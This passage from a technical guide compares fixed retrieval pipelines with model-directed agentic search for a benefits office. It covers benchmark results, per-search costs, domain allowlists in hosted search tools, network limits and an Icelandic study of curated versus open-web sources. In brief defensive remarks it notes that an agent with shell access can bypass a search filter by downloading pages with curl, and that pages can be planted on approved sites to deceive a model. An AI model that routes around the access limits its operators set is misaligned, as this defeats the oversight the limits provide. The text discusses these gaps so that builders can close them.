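Corpus size also affects which documents are retrieved. Chen and colleagues added a general web collection to BrowseComp-Plus, bringing it to 9.8 million documents. (They describe this as roughly 10 times larger, but by their own counts it is about 98 times larger.) With the complete question as the query, the share of evidence documents in the largest Qwen3 retriever's top five fell from 14.5% to 11.6%. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, one of the weaker models, fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with that retriever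 but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. The researchers did not run GPT-5 or the other strong agents on the larger corpus.

### The provider's index

An agent on the "open web" searches a search provider's index, and the customer cannot see which pages that index leaves out.

A page enters a search provider's index only if the provider's crawler, a program that visits and copies pages, finds it and the publisher lets the crawler in. Publishers can ask crawlers to stay away through a robots.txt file, refuse their requests, or put articles behind a login, and they can treat each company's crawler differently. A newspaper may therefore appear in one provider's results but not another's, although a person can read it in any browser.

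When Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus, they dropped 137 questions after a failed download, or 12% of those for which o3 had supplied evidence. In some cases o3 had invented the address, and in others the researchers' software could not copy the page. The paper does not separate the two, so the figure gives a rough idea of how often software fails to reach a page but does not measure blocking by publishers.

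Ranking then determines which few of the indexed pages reach the model. The conference version of *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) notes that search providers do not disclose their ranking methods, which may differ between companies and change over time. On the frozen corpus, Claude Opus 4's accuracy more than doubled when only the retriever changed. A provider could therefore alter a customer's answers by changing its ranking, even if the model, the prompt and the web stayed the same.

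GPT-5 scored 59.9% on the same questions through Google's search interface, a result between its two scores on the frozen corpus. Both the documents and the ranking differed, so this comparison cannot show which mattered more. Comparisons between models have the same difficulty, and Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues warn that an agent's score can change because of the search service even when the agent has not changed. Differences in harnesses add to the problem on the live web. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, describes its BrowseComp scores as not strictly comparable because the harness differs between models.

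The provider therefore now shares control over what the corpus includes. It can check whether a page is in its index, remove the page, and keep dated copies. The customer usually sees only each query's results, and the engines behind the chat products already differ in how many links they return and which sites they favour.

Suppose a deep-research system writes a report on savings limits and misses a recent court ruling. The publisher may have blocked the crawler, the crawler may not have reached the page yet, the search engine may have ranked it thirtieth, or the model may have received the link and not used it. If the customer has saved the search results, they can check whether the link was among them. If it wasn't, only the provider can find out why. With a closed corpus, the benefits office could check its own list for the ruling, then rerun the saved query to see where it ranked.

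## Deciding whether a task needs model-directed search

The benefits office has to decide whether to let a model direct the search of its 500 pages. This would cost more and take longer than the fixed pipeline, and runs would be harder to repeat. Whether the model would find enough extra information to justify these drawbacks depends mostly on the questions people ask.

### One lookup or several

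A simple test is whether someone could write every necessary query before reading any results. They could for "What is the savings limit for the winter supplement?" but not for the Colorado question, because the name "High Plains" appears only in a result.

A fixed pipeline can also handle some questions that seem to need several steps. Finding the inheritance exemption on page 340 takes a query such as "exemptions from savings limits", but that query can be written without reading page 212 first. The office's code could send it with every question about savings, and the pipeline would still be fixed. Comparing two benefits takes two lookups, but they can run at the same time.

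In other cases, whether a task needs model-directed search depends on how well the builder knows the corpus. The AI company Mistral gives an example in *Agentic Search. More accurate and efficient results from your AI systems* (2026), in which a model had to find total US defence spending over the calendar months of 1953. Its first search returned monthly Treasury bulletins that each covered part of the year. The model searched again with later dates and found the February 1954 bulletin, which has all twelve months in one table. It read that page and added up the monthly figures to get $44,463 million. Someone who knew that a later bulletin covers the full year could have written the second query at the start.

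Mistral sells tools for model-directed search but recommends a single lookup for short documents, high-volume searches and questions whose likely source is known in advance. Most questions to a benefits office probably fit that description.

### A fixed pipeline with better parts

Many comparisons set an agent against a very basic fixed pipeline, which makes the agent look better. In *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026) added three parts to the fixed pipeline. A router compares each question with sample questions to decide whether it needs a lookup. A rewriter has a model draft a short passage that might answer the question, then searches with that passage. A reranker uses a small model to score each of the 20 best matches against the question and reorders them.

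The agent had one search tool and chose whether to search, how to word the query and whether to search again. The agent and the fixed pipeline used the same collections: financial advice, a grammar forum, general questions about Wikipedia, and claims to check against Wikipedia.

| What the researchers compared | Fixed pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search, finance (F1) | 95.7 | 98.8 |
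| Deciding whether to search, grammar (F1) | 96.6 | 99.8 |
| Deciding whether to search, claims (F1) | 87.9 | 64.6 |
| Wording the query, average of four collections (NDCG@10) | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| Picking the best documents, average of two collections (NDCG@10) | 49.5 | 43.9 |
| Finance answers judged correct, largest model | 95.5% | 91.8% |

F1 combines precision (how many of the lookups were appropriate) with recall (how many of the questions that needed a lookup got one). NDCG@10 measures how close the relevant documents are to the top of the first ten results:

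DCG@10 = Σ (2^lᵢ − 1) / log(1 + i), for i = 1 to 10

Here lᵢ is the relevance label of the document in position i. Dividing DCG@10 by its highest possible value gives a score from 0 to 1, shown in the table multiplied by 100.

The agent looked up only about half of the claims it should have checked (49.3% recall), which is a concern for anyone auditing a boundary. It evidently skipped lookups even though it had been told that its knowledge might be outdated. At the benefits office, it would answer from memory whenever it skipped one. Ferrazzi and colleagues attribute the low recall to the agent often searching when it shouldn't have, but that mistake would lower precision, and their figures imply a precision of about 94%.

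The agent's advantage in wording queries came mostly from the general questions, where it scored 51.7 and the fixed pipeline scored 43.9. On the finance questions, the two were level, and sending the user's question unchanged worked slightly better than either.

Reranking produced a better set of documents than letting the agent search again. The agent searched again on only 10% of questions, and about half the documents it then retrieved were repeats. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about agents that search many times. A builder can also put a reranker inside an agent's search tool, as Ferrazzi and colleagues recommend.

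Both designs improved at a similar rate as the model got larger, across four sizes of the same model from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On finance, the agent gave more correct answers with the smallest model, and the fixed pipeline was about three points ahead with the three larger ones.

The agent read 2.7 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process) as the fixed pipeline on finance questions and 3.6 times as many on grammar questions, although it never took more than three turns. It took about one and a half times as long on average. With the largest model, a finance question took 63 seconds with the fixed pipeline and 94 seconds with the agent.

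### Equal averages, different mistakes

*Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of model-directed search. Both of its systems used Claude Sonnet 5 and the same search backend, including a reranker, over 46,709 documents from Taiwanese government archives. The fixed pipeline turned each question into several queries, pooled the results and gave the model the best 15 passages. The agent wrote its own queries and received five passages per search.

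A judge model scored answers to 120 questions on a scale of 1 to 5. The agent averaged 4.21 and the fixed pipeline 4.12, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.65). The same model answering without documents averaged 2.31, so having the archive affected the average score about 20 times as much as how it was searched. The paper doesn't report token counts or delays.

The average scores are similar, but there are large differences on individual questions. The agent scored higher on 41, the fixed pipeline on 44, and they tied on 35.

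One question concerned an edict relayed on the ninth day of the fifth month. The software had split the relevant document into two passages, and the fixed pipeline's code, which kept only one passage per document, kept the wrong one. The model then answered that no such record existed. The agent reached the same useless passage on its third search, put the date back into its query, and found the right passage on its fourth. This looks like a fault in the fixed pipeline's code, and keeping both passages would probably have fixed it without an agent.

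Another question was how much customs revenue officials had actually transferred to Fujian. The correct answer is 340,000 taels of silver. In its second query, the agent searched for the total amount allocated instead, which brought up a later, separate transfer. The agent then added three transfers and answered 1,100,000 taels. The fixed pipeline had searched with several phrasings and retrieved the right document and another that confirmed it.

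The agent had an advantage when the first search failed. On the 18 questions where the gold document appeared only in a later search, the agent scored 0.54 points higher on average. Every question in the set had a single gold document, which suits a fixed pipeline. Questions that lead from one document to the next would probably favour the agent more.

### Long documents and hard questions

Model-directed search has its clearest successes where the answer is deep inside a long document. Microsoft's AgenticRAG, the harness of Suresh and colleagues, has four tools for this:

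- Search accepts up to five phrasings at once and returns up to ten results for each.
- Find looks for given words or phrases inside one document.
- Open returns up to 1,800 lines of a document from a chosen starting point.
- Summarize is for long runs. Once the conversation reaches 128,000 tokens, the model records its findings and names the results to keep, and the harness deletes the other results from the context. An auditor therefore needs a separate copy of them.

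On FinanceBench, where company filings average 143 pages, the agent answered 92% of questions correctly, while traditional RAG answered 24%. The agent used about 115,000 tokens per question, 7.8 times as many as a single lookup. On BRIGHT, a set of difficult forum questions with long web pages as the corpus, the agent used 2.6 times as many tokens as a single lookup. Its recall at rank one (roughly, how often it put a right page first) was 49.6%, compared with 8.4% for the lookup.

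Suresh and colleagues call the BRIGHT result a 5.9-fold improvement, but they also say that Microsoft's search system gives up some quality for speed and scale. The best embedding model they list reached 27.8% with a single lookup, so a builder who can choose a better retriever should expect a smaller gain. The gap was also smaller on a task much closer to the benefits office's: on 200 customer-support questions over 6,221 help articles, the agent scored 0.96 for factuality and a fixed lookup scored 0.85.

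The agent did badly when a question needed many documents. For example, questions about the programming language Pony have about seven relevant pages each. On these questions, the agent's recall at rank one with GPT-5-mini was 4.8%, below BM25's 5.4%. The harness steers the agent towards reading a few promising documents closely rather than covering many.

Mistral measured the effects of repeated searching and of opening documents separately. On its version of FinanceBench, the model GLM-5.2 scored 26.7% with one lookup and 79.3% when it could search repeatedly. Adding tools to open and navigate documents raised the score to 86.0%, cut token use by a third, and reduced the average delay from 108 to 71 seconds. Mistral left the index at its default settings, so a tuned fixed pipeline might have done considerably better than 26.7%. The company doesn't report the delay for a single lookup.

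Li and colleagues tested an agent that searches raw files with commands such as grep. In their BrowseComp-Plus comparison, the model directed the search on both sides, but their document-ranking tests include single lookups. Across six collections, the agent averaged 68.5 on NDCG@10, compared with 47.0 for the best conventional method. On SciFact, where the task is to find abstracts that support or refute a scientific claim, the agent scored 75.7 and the best conventional method 75.5. A scientific claim usually contains the same technical terms as the abstract, which may be why one lookup was enough.

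Searching without an index works poorly on larger collections. When Li and colleagues doubled the BrowseComp-Plus corpus to 200,000 documents, accuracy on a sample of 100 questions fell by 13.6 points, and cost and delay more than doubled. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5% and 20 runs reached the limit on tool calls. On the original corpus, a small model searching without an index scored 73%, while an agent with an embedding retriever scored 45%. The small model cost about 10 cents per question, compared with 5 for the agent with the retriever. The paper lists the small model's delays as 1,820 to 8,712 seconds, depending on how the harness trimmed old results. If these are times per question, the user waits from half an hour to almost two and a half hours.

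### What eight searches cost

Suppose an office answers 10,000 questions a month through a provider's web search. Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* both list a price of $10 per 1,000 searches, and both providers also charge for the returned text as model input. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

Suppose the instructions and question take B = 1,000 tokens and each search returns R = 5,000 tokens, about two average web pages by Anthropic's estimate. The final answer takes 500 tokens, and each query the model writes takes 200, including its reasoning. In the fixed pipeline, code sends the query and the model reads B + R = 6,000 tokens once.

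An agent reads its earlier results again at every step, and Anthropic charges for them each time. With n searches one after another, the model reads the instructions n + 1 times, the first result n times, the next n − 1 times, and so on. The total input is

(n + 1)B + R · n(n + 1)/2

For eight searches this comes to 189,000 tokens. (The formula leaves out the model's own earlier queries, which add a little more.)

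| Design | Search fees | Input | Output | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lookup, Sonnet 5.5 | $100 | $120 | $50 | $270 |
| Eight searches, Sonnet 5.5 | $800 | $3,780 | $210 | $4,790 |
| Eight searches, Sonnet 5.5 with caching | $800 | $1,173 | $210 | $2,183 |
| Eight searches, Haiku 5.5 | $800 | $189 | $11 | $1,000 |

Without caching, which discounts text the model has already processed, eight searches cost almost 18 times as much as one lookup, mainly because the model rereads so much text. Caching more than halves the bill. Because of the n(n + 1)/2 term, halving the number of searches cuts input by about 70%. With Haiku 5.5, a much cheaper model, search fees make up 80% of the cost. An office that searches its own files can pay less per search, since OpenAI charges $2.50 per 1,000 file searches.

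In this example, the agent reads about 31 times as many tokens as the fixed pipeline, far above the ratios in the studies. The agents in those studies mostly stopped sooner. Some of the published totals may also count each result only once, so they are not reliable for estimating cost.

Most of the delay comes from the model. In the fixed pipeline of Ferrazzi and colleagues, retrieval took at most 5% of the time, and writing the search passage and the answer took nearly all the rest. Eight searches in sequence require nine model calls, so a faster index would barely reduce the delay. Sending several queries at once can reduce it by cutting the number of calls. When Suresh and colleagues allowed only one query per search, their agent needed 6.8 tool calls on average instead of 4.8, with about the same recall.

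### Mixed designs

An office can run the fixed lookup on every question and start model-directed search only when the lookup fails. If a fraction p of questions goes on to the second stage, the monthly cost is

C_fixed + p · C_model

With the uncached Sonnet prices and p = 20%, the mixture costs $270 + 0.2 × $4,790 = $1,228. It is cheaper than using the agent for every question unless more than 94% of questions need the second stage.

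The difficulty is detecting when the fixed pipeline has failed. Code can check for low match scores, or for a reply that the passages don't contain the answer. In the Taiwanese examples, the pipeline's reply that no edict existed would have started the agent, which found the edict, while the correct customs figure would have gone out unchanged. But these checks miss confident wrong answers. A claimant with an inheritance would still get a refusal based on page 212, which looks like a complete answer.

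A router can also choose the design before any search begins. Microsoft's pre-production system sends complex questions to the agent and simple ones to traditional RAG. Suresh and colleagues report good early signs but give no figures. A router has little information for recognizing a complex question that looks simple, as in the inheritance example.

An office can also run both designs and choose between the answers. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare each pair of answers with the passages they cited. The average score rose to 4.36, while always choosing the better answer would have given 4.45. When the scores differed and GPT-5.5 made a choice, it picked the higher-scoring answer in 50 of 67 cases. This approach requires running two systems and a comparison, so it suits small numbers of important questions.

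Finally, code can run the first lookup every time and then let the model search further. This prevents the skipped lookups on the Wikipedia claims, although the model can still ignore what the lookup returns. None of these comparisons tested this design.

### Choosing a design

1. Collect a few hundred real questions and mark the documents that answer each one. Note whether someone could have written all the queries in advance.
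2. Build a fixed pipeline with several phrasings per question and a reranker. Add standing queries for known gaps, such as exemptions, and test it on the collected questions.
3. Trace each failure to its stage, and first repair missing documents, poor rankings, badly cut pages and misread passages there. Failures where a query depended on an earlier result, or where the answer was deep in a long document, are the ones that call for model-directed search.
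4. Run model-directed search on the same questions with the same corpus and model, several times each. Count the answers that get worse as well as those that improve.
5. If few answers improve, keep the fixed pipeline. If many improve and code can detect the original failures, run the fixed lookup first. If the wording of a question reveals which design it needs, use a router. If neither works and mistakes are expensive, run both designs, or let the model direct every search after a compulsory first lookup.
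6. Cap the number of searches, then check the cost and delay on real traffic.

The next table shows what each choice does to the knowledge boundary. Except in the last row, every search stays within one closed corpus.

| Design | Listable | Replaceable | Inspectable | Repeatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | Yes | Yes | A few passages per answer | The search, yes |
| Fixed first, agent after a failure | Yes | Yes, but an edit may change which questions reach the agent | Passages, the reason for the second stage, and the agent's whole run | The first stage, yes; the agent's sequence of searches, no |
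| Router | Yes | Yes | Also needs a record of the router's choice | The choice, if fixed code makes it; then as for the chosen design |
| Both, then choose | Yes | Yes | Both runs and the comparison | The fixed search only; the choice may vary |
| Agent after a compulsory lookup | Yes | Yes | The agent's whole run | The first lookup, yes; later searches, no |
| Fixed first, open web after a failure | Only for the first stage | Only for the first stage | For the web, only what the provider returns | Only the first stage |

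The last design covers more questions but takes some answers from outside the approved pages. If p is 20%, a lawyer who has approved all 500 pages has approved the sources for only 80% of the answers. The office would need to record which stage produced each answer and tell claimants when an answer came from the web.

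## Restricting the sites a model may use

An organisation that lets a model search the web can still restrict it to sites the organisation trusts. The benefits office might approve the websites of the tax authority, the courts and a few national charities, so that the model can find a recent ruling without reading forums and advertisements. The office can apply this list by instructing the model to prefer those sites, setting a filter in the search tool, or limiting which addresses the machine that runs the model's tools can reach.

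| Method | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Request in the prompt | Nothing for certain, though the model may choose the named sites more often | Every site the tools can reach |
| Filter in the search tool | Search results from unapproved sites | Other tools, such as a page fetcher or a command shell |
| Limit on network addresses | Connections from that machine to unapproved addresses | Searches that the model's provider runs on its own servers |

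All three leave the model's parametric knowledge untouched, and none of them checks individual pages on an approved site.

### Asking the model

An experiment in Iceland measured the effect of such a request. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, tested a question-answering service about the European Union before its launch. The University of Iceland runs the service, Evrópuvefurinn, and was reviving it for a referendum on 29 August 2026 about whether to resume talks on joining the EU.

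The service's web-search prompt named 97 trusted domains, including EU institutions, Icelandic ministries, statistics offices and some news outlets. It instructed the model to prefer them to blogs, opinion columns and social media, and not to use partisan sites as evidence for facts. The researchers put 287 questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro twice, once with the full prompt and once without the section on choosing sources. Of the 574 requests, 549 produced an answer.

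Including the section that requested listed domains raised their share of citations from 12% (of 1,330) to 21% (of 1,183), but most citations still went elsewhere.

Some of those citations followed the instructions, because the prompt allowed other reputable sources where the listed ones were inadequate. A stricter wording, such as "cite only these domains", might have had more effect, but the researchers didn't test one. They also removed the whole section of the prompt at once, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the list from that of the advice against blogs.

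The rest of the set-up seems to have mattered at least as much as the request. In the service's own answers to the same 287 questions, the model never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and Iceland's most widely used news source. In the prompt experiment, it cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. Both runs used the same model and search plug-in, but the experiment collected citations in a fixed format instead of reading them from the answer text, and the two ran a few days apart. Einarsson and colleagues conclude that a measurement on one configuration may not hold for another, so builders should count citations on the exact system they will release.

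### Filters in hosted search tools

A hosted search tool is a web search that the model's provider runs on its own servers during a request. The developer can send it an allowlist of the only domains it may use, or a blocklist of domains it may not use. The provider's software applies the filter, so the model cannot override it.

The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Server tools* and OpenAI's *Web search*.

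| | Anthropic, search | Anthropic, page fetching | OpenAI, search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist and blocklist together | Error | Error | Described as alternatives, but OpenAI's own example sends both |
| Subdomains of a listed domain | Included | Included | Included |
| Entry with a path, such as example.com/blog | Covers pages under that path | Never matches | Only domains described |

OpenAI accepts up to 100 allowed domains or up to 100 blocked ones. The Icelandic list of 97 would just fit, and it could be shortened because its europa.eu entry would cover 18 of the others. Anthropic warns that a long list can make a search request too large and cause it to fail.

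Anthropic's search tool can filter by path, but its page fetcher compares only domains. Suppose the benefits office wants only the guidance section of a charity's site and enters "example.com/guidance" in both tools' allowlists. Search would return pages from that section, but the fetcher would not open any page on the site. The office would have to give the fetcher the bare domain, which would let the model open the rest of the site too. If the same entry were in both blocklists, search would exclude the section, but the fetcher could still open it.

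The search and fetch tools also each need their own domain list. Anthropic's fetcher opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as in the user's message, a search result or an earlier page, according to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*. The model therefore can't visit an address it has made up. But if only the search tool has an allowlist, the model may follow a link from an approved page to an unapproved one. For agents that run on Anthropic's platform, Anthropic's *Tools* describes domain lists for both tools and a way to switch either one off.

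Google Cloud's *Grounding API* shows an optional list of domains to exclude from Google Search results. Google also sells access to a smaller index, whose contents it chooses from what Google Search offers. Google Cloud's *Web Grounding for Enterprise* recommends this index for regulated industries such as finance and healthcare.

### Searching only stored pages

OpenAI's tool also has a setting that turns off live access, which is on by default. With live access off, the model receives only pages OpenAI has already stored or indexed. The setting does not restrict which sites those pages come from, so a builder who also wants to limit sites has to add a domain filter.

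Cache-only search turns off live access, but it doesn't search a frozen corpus as BrowseComp-Plus does. The customer can't choose the date of the stored copies or stop OpenAI from replacing them, so the same query may return something different next month. The copies may also be out of date. For example, if a savings limit changed yesterday, the stored page could still give the old one.

A model can receive an old page even when live access is on. Anthropic's fetcher stores pages to save time and may return an outdated copy. It attaches the retrieval time to the content, and an auditor should keep that timestamp.

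### Filters that disappear on the way

Many developers reach a model through another company's service or a software library, which has to pass the filter on. OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one interface, has both kinds of list. But according to OpenRouter's *Web Search*, when a request uses OpenAI's own search, OpenRouter ignores a blocklist without returning an error, so the answer may use blocked sites as sources. With Perplexity's search, OpenRouter supports neither kind of list.

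By default, OpenRouter uses the model provider's own search when there is one. A blocklist that works with an Anthropic model would therefore stop working after a switch to an OpenAI model, even if the developer changed nothing else.

OpenAI's earlier "preview" search tool also causes problems, because it has no domain filters and ignores the cache-only setting. Cloudflare's *Web Search* directs developers who use OpenAI models through Cloudflare to that older tool. Client libraries can also be out of date. The tidyverse documentation for ellmer, a library for the R programming language, gives a maximum of 20 allowed domains for OpenAI's search and lists no blocklist setting.

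Developers can test the restriction before launch by asking a question whose answer appears on an excluded site, then checking whether that site is among the sources. OpenAI can return every URL the model consulted, including those it did not cite. The test is worth repeating after every change of model, library or intermediary.

### Limiting what the machine can reach

A search filter applies only to the search tool. An agent that can also run shell commands can bypass the filter by downloading a page with a program such as curl. A network limit prevents this by blocking every program's connections to unlisted addresses.

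Anthropic describes such a list, set by an administrator for everyone, for organisations that run its desktop app with a model provider they choose. In ordinary chats and in Cowork, the app's mode for longer tasks, the app checks every page request against the list, including redirects. If the list is empty, the app refuses every request. The list also limits shell commands in the sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent runs programs.

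The list does not apply to hosted search, because those searches run on the provider's servers rather than the user's machine. A page the app would refuse to open can therefore still reach the model as a search result. An organisation can prevent this by turning web search off, or by connecting the app to its own search server that covers only approved documents.

Coding sessions have more gaps:

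- The list approves page requests to the named sites in advance but does not block requests to others. In the mode that new coding sessions use by default, the app doesn't ask the user first.
- On Windows, shell commands run outside the sandbox and can reach anything the company's network allows.
- Connectors that run on the user's own machine are outside the sandbox as well.

A company firewall adds a separate outer layer of restriction. Microsoft is previewing a service that filters agents' web traffic much as companies filter their employees' traffic.

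The notation for domains also differs between Anthropic's hosted tools and its desktop app. In the hosted tools, "example.com" includes all its subdomains and "*.example.com" causes an error. In the desktop app's list, "*.example.com" is valid and covers the subdomains, but not example.com itself. An administrator who copied a list from one to the other could change what it covers without noticing.

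An organisation-wide list may also permit every site by default. ServiceNow, a business software company, sells agents that carry out tasks on other companies' websites. According to ServiceNow's *Configure allowed websites for Now Assist AI web agents*, its list initially contains a single asterisk, which permits all sites. The agent tests its connection by opening Google, so an administrator who writes a stricter list must include "google.com" or "*.google.com". The second entry also permits Google Docs and Google Sites, where almost anyone can publish a page.

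Enforced limits sometimes fail too, because of software faults, wrong settings or a route nobody thought to close, so the organisation still needs a log of the addresses its agents contacted.

### A medical assistant

OpenAI illustrates its filter with a question about how the diabetes drug semaglutide is used. The example allows five sites: PubMed (a database of medical papers), ClinicalTrials.gov (a register of trials), the World Health Organization, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the US Food and Drug Administration. It also blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia, which is redundant because none of them is on an allowed domain.

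A clinic could adapt the example like this:

| Setting | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed domains | The five sites, with fda.gov in place of www.fda.gov | The FDA keeps its approved drug labels on a different subdomain |
| Blocked domains | None | The allowlist already excludes everything else |
| Search | Compulsory | OpenAI's example lets the model decide whether to search |
| Live access | On | A stored page may be older than a new safety warning |
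| Full source list | On | The clinic can see what the model consulted as well as what it cited |

Suppose a patient asks whether to stop taking semaglutide before an operation. The settings keep Reddit posts and weight-loss clinics' websites out of the search results, but a lot of doubtful material can still affect the answer.

Some of a model's answer comes from its training, so even if a clinic forces it to search, the model may still give advice that doctors have revised since it was trained.

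PubMed covers papers of very different quality. A search of this one approved domain may return a large trial, a report on a single patient or a study of mice. PubMed also keeps the records of retracted papers, and the model has to check for the retraction notice. Often the model will see only the abstract, because the full article is on a publisher's site that the clinic did not allow.

The organisations running the trials write the entries on ClinicalTrials.gov, so a model can retrieve a company's description of its own study from a government website.

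The patient can also bring in outside material by pasting a forum post into the question, since a search filter doesn't apply to the user's message.

The list may also leave out important sites. Four of the five are American, so a British clinic would need to add the sites that publish British guidance. Otherwise the assistant might give a patient well-sourced advice that differs from the guidance the patient's surgeon follows.

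### Curated articles against the open web

The Icelandic study also compared a closed corpus with the open web, which shows what an organisation gains and loses by heavily restricting its sources. The corpus contained about 670 articles on EU matters, which experts wrote and editors approved between 2011 and 2013, during Iceland's previous attempt to join the EU. Nobody had updated the articles since.

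The researchers had no questions from real users yet, so they generated them. They collected material from esbvaktin.is, a fact-checking project about the referendum, and grouped it by theme. A model wrote questions from passages in each group. The 287 questions covered policy, history, comparisons with other countries, arguments in the public debate, common misconceptions and the referendum itself.

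Gemini models answered every question twice, once with the closest articles from the corpus, which a fixed pipeline supplied, and once with their own web searches, using the prompt that included the trusted domains.

Five paid reviewers then produced 551 evaluations of 449 of the answers. The reviewers, whom the paper calls domain experts, were social science students with a background in European affairs. Three were master's students, one was a doctoral student and one was an undergraduate. They judged each answer against seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it was accurate and whether it addressed the question, and separately flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

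| | Curated articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answers reviewed | 262 | 187 |
| Addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Answers with at least one flagged source | 16 (6%) | 65 (35%) |
| Reasons for the flags | 18 outdated | 87 untrustworthy, 23 irrelevant |
| Publishable with minor edits, among answers that addressed the question | 87% | 72% |

The 6% and the 35% measure different things, because reviewers could flag a curated article only for being outdated and a web page only for being untrustworthy or irrelevant. The 35% is meaningful by itself, but the study can't show how much more trustworthy the curated articles were. The problem looks smaller when counted by source instead of by answer, because the 110 web flags fell on about 10% of the 1,088 citations in the reviewed answers.

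The flags are also individual opinions. Two reviewers independently flagged a source on only six answers, too few to measure how well they agreed. The reviewers could see which answers came from the web. Einarsson and colleagues also acknowledge that specialists in EU affairs may have views on membership that affected which sources they trusted.

Reviewers wrote 77 comments on web sources. They objected to a partisan outlet in 17 of them and to an opinion piece in 16. In another 15, they asked for the primary source behind a secondary report.

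Answers with a flagged source read about as well as the others and stuck to the question about as often, with no statistically significant difference. An ordinary quality check would therefore have missed part of the problem. But reviewers judged 47% of the answers with a flagged source publishable, compared with 81% of the others, so a careful editor would sometimes have noticed something wrong without checking each source.

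By contrast, answers from the curated corpus more often failed to address the question. Reviewers saw both versions for 179 questions. Only the web answer addressed the question in 82 cases, and only the curated answer did in 8. When the curated answer failed, the model had usually said that the articles did not contain enough information. For a public service, such a reply is much better than an invented answer, although the scoring counts it as a failure.

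Einarsson and colleagues attribute the gaps largely to the age of the corpus. Age surely explains part of the problem, since articles from 2013 cannot describe a debate in 2026. The curated answers failed to address 55% of questions about historical context and 31% of those about the referendum itself, though the second figure rests on very few questions. The 55% figure suggests that the articles also left out older subjects, so updating them would not fill every gap.

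### A domain is not a document

An allowlist restricts a model to approved sites, but it doesn't specify which pages on those sites the model may use. Before a lawyer approves 500 pages of benefits guidance, someone can read each page, but when the lawyer approves a whole domain, most of its pages have not been reviewed. The site's owner can also change any page later without telling anyone.

Approved sites also carry writing by outsiders. Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news site, received eight flags in the study. Its flags for untrustworthiness were all on opinion pieces contributed by members of the public. Vísir keeps these pieces in a clearly separate section, but a domain filter allows or blocks the whole site. An allowlist also doesn't protect against a page planted on an approved site to deceive the model.

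The Icelandic list shows how hard it is even for careful people to choose domains. Turning it from a request into a strict filter would have these effects:

- The model could not use RÚV, because the list omits its domain, even though the public rates RÚV the most politically independent outlet in the survey the researchers used.
- It could use English Wikipedia, which the list includes "for orientation only". A filter can't pass on that condition, and six reviewers' comments objected to Wikipedia in one language or another.
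- It could cite europeanmovement.ie, which the list counts as a reputable news outlet. One reviewer flagged an article as not neutral precisely because the European Movement had published it.
- It could use doi.org, but that site mainly redirects readers to publishers' own sites. A filter that checks redirects would refuse the article unless the publisher was also on the list.

The Icelandic researchers also left the service's own articles off the list because they wanted to evaluate outside sources. Several reviewers noticed that the model had cited a weaker page when a good article from the service existed. The researchers suggest adding the service's site to the list for public use, which is easy and doesn't exclude any other source.

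Despite these faults, a list can remove much of the worst material. In the study, more than half of the citations to one tabloid-style site were flagged, as were 27% of those to a broadcaster with a declared anti-EU position, compared with 10% for esbvaktin.is, the site cited most often. Blocking the few worst sites would avoid many of the flagged pages without losing much coverage. An organisation would have to keep adding to the blocklist, though, whereas an allowlist excludes new sites automatically.

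### Who should choose the sources

Einarsson and colleagues are wary of letting a public body restrict its service to an approved list of sites. They argue that such a list makes the answers more reliable but gives editorial power to whoever maintains it and conflicts with open access to information. People disagree about what makes a source trustworthy, and it is unclear whether an AI provider should decide. They would rather services measured and disclosed the quality of their sources. They also discuss lighter measures, such as showing readers why the service used a source, having independent experts label sources, and letting users choose the permitted sites before they ask. They have not tested any of these.

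The objection is serious, particularly before a referendum. The trusted list is mostly governments, EU institutions and other official bodies. A service limited to it might explain EU law well but leave out arguments that opponents of membership publish mainly in opinion columns. An answer could be one-sided even if all its sources were sound, so the researchers want future reviews to score balance separately.

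But a service that searches the open web also involves editorial choices, because the search company's ranking and the model's selections decide which outlets reach the reader. The public can't inspect either. In the Icelandic service, these choices led to heavy use of Útvarp Saga, the outlet with the most flags, and no use of RÚV. A published list at least lets people see an omission and complain about it. The university also exercised editorial power when it approved its own articles, and few people would call that censorship. The list limits only what the service presents as evidence, so citizens can still read any site they like.

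Whether a source is suitable also depends on what the answer uses it for. One reviewer flagged a page when an answer cited it for facts, but considered the same page entirely appropriate in an answer about what people were saying in the debate. A domain filter cannot make that distinction because it checks only the page's address.

A builder can partly achieve this by having code run two searches, one for facts with a strict allowlist and one for opinions with a wider allowlist. The service can then present the opinions as the views of named people. The public body would publish both lists with dates and reasons, and give outsiders a way to challenge an entry. When the approved sites don't contain an answer, the service should tell the user, as the Icelandic service usually did when its articles were insufficient.

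## How a model's memory steers its searches

An allowlist limits which sites a model may read, but the model still chooses among their pages, and what it learned in training (its parametric knowledge) influences the choice. This knowledge can also affect whether the model searches, what it searches for, and when it decides it has found enough.

Suppose a claimant who has just inherited £12,000 asks about the winter supplement, and two models search the benefits office's 500 pages for an answer. One model has learned from other countries' rules that benefits often ignore recent inheritances, while the other has learned only that the supplement has a £10,000 limit.

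| | Remembers inheritance exemptions | Remembers the £10,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
| First query | "recent inheritance exempt from savings limit" | "winter supplement £10,000 savings limit" |
| Page it opens | 340, then 212 | 212 |
| It stops when | Page 340 confirms the exemption and page 212 the limit | Page 212 confirms the figure |
| Answer | Yes | No |

Both models searched the same corpus and can cite an approved page. A lawyer could not have predicted from the list of pages which answer the claimant would get.

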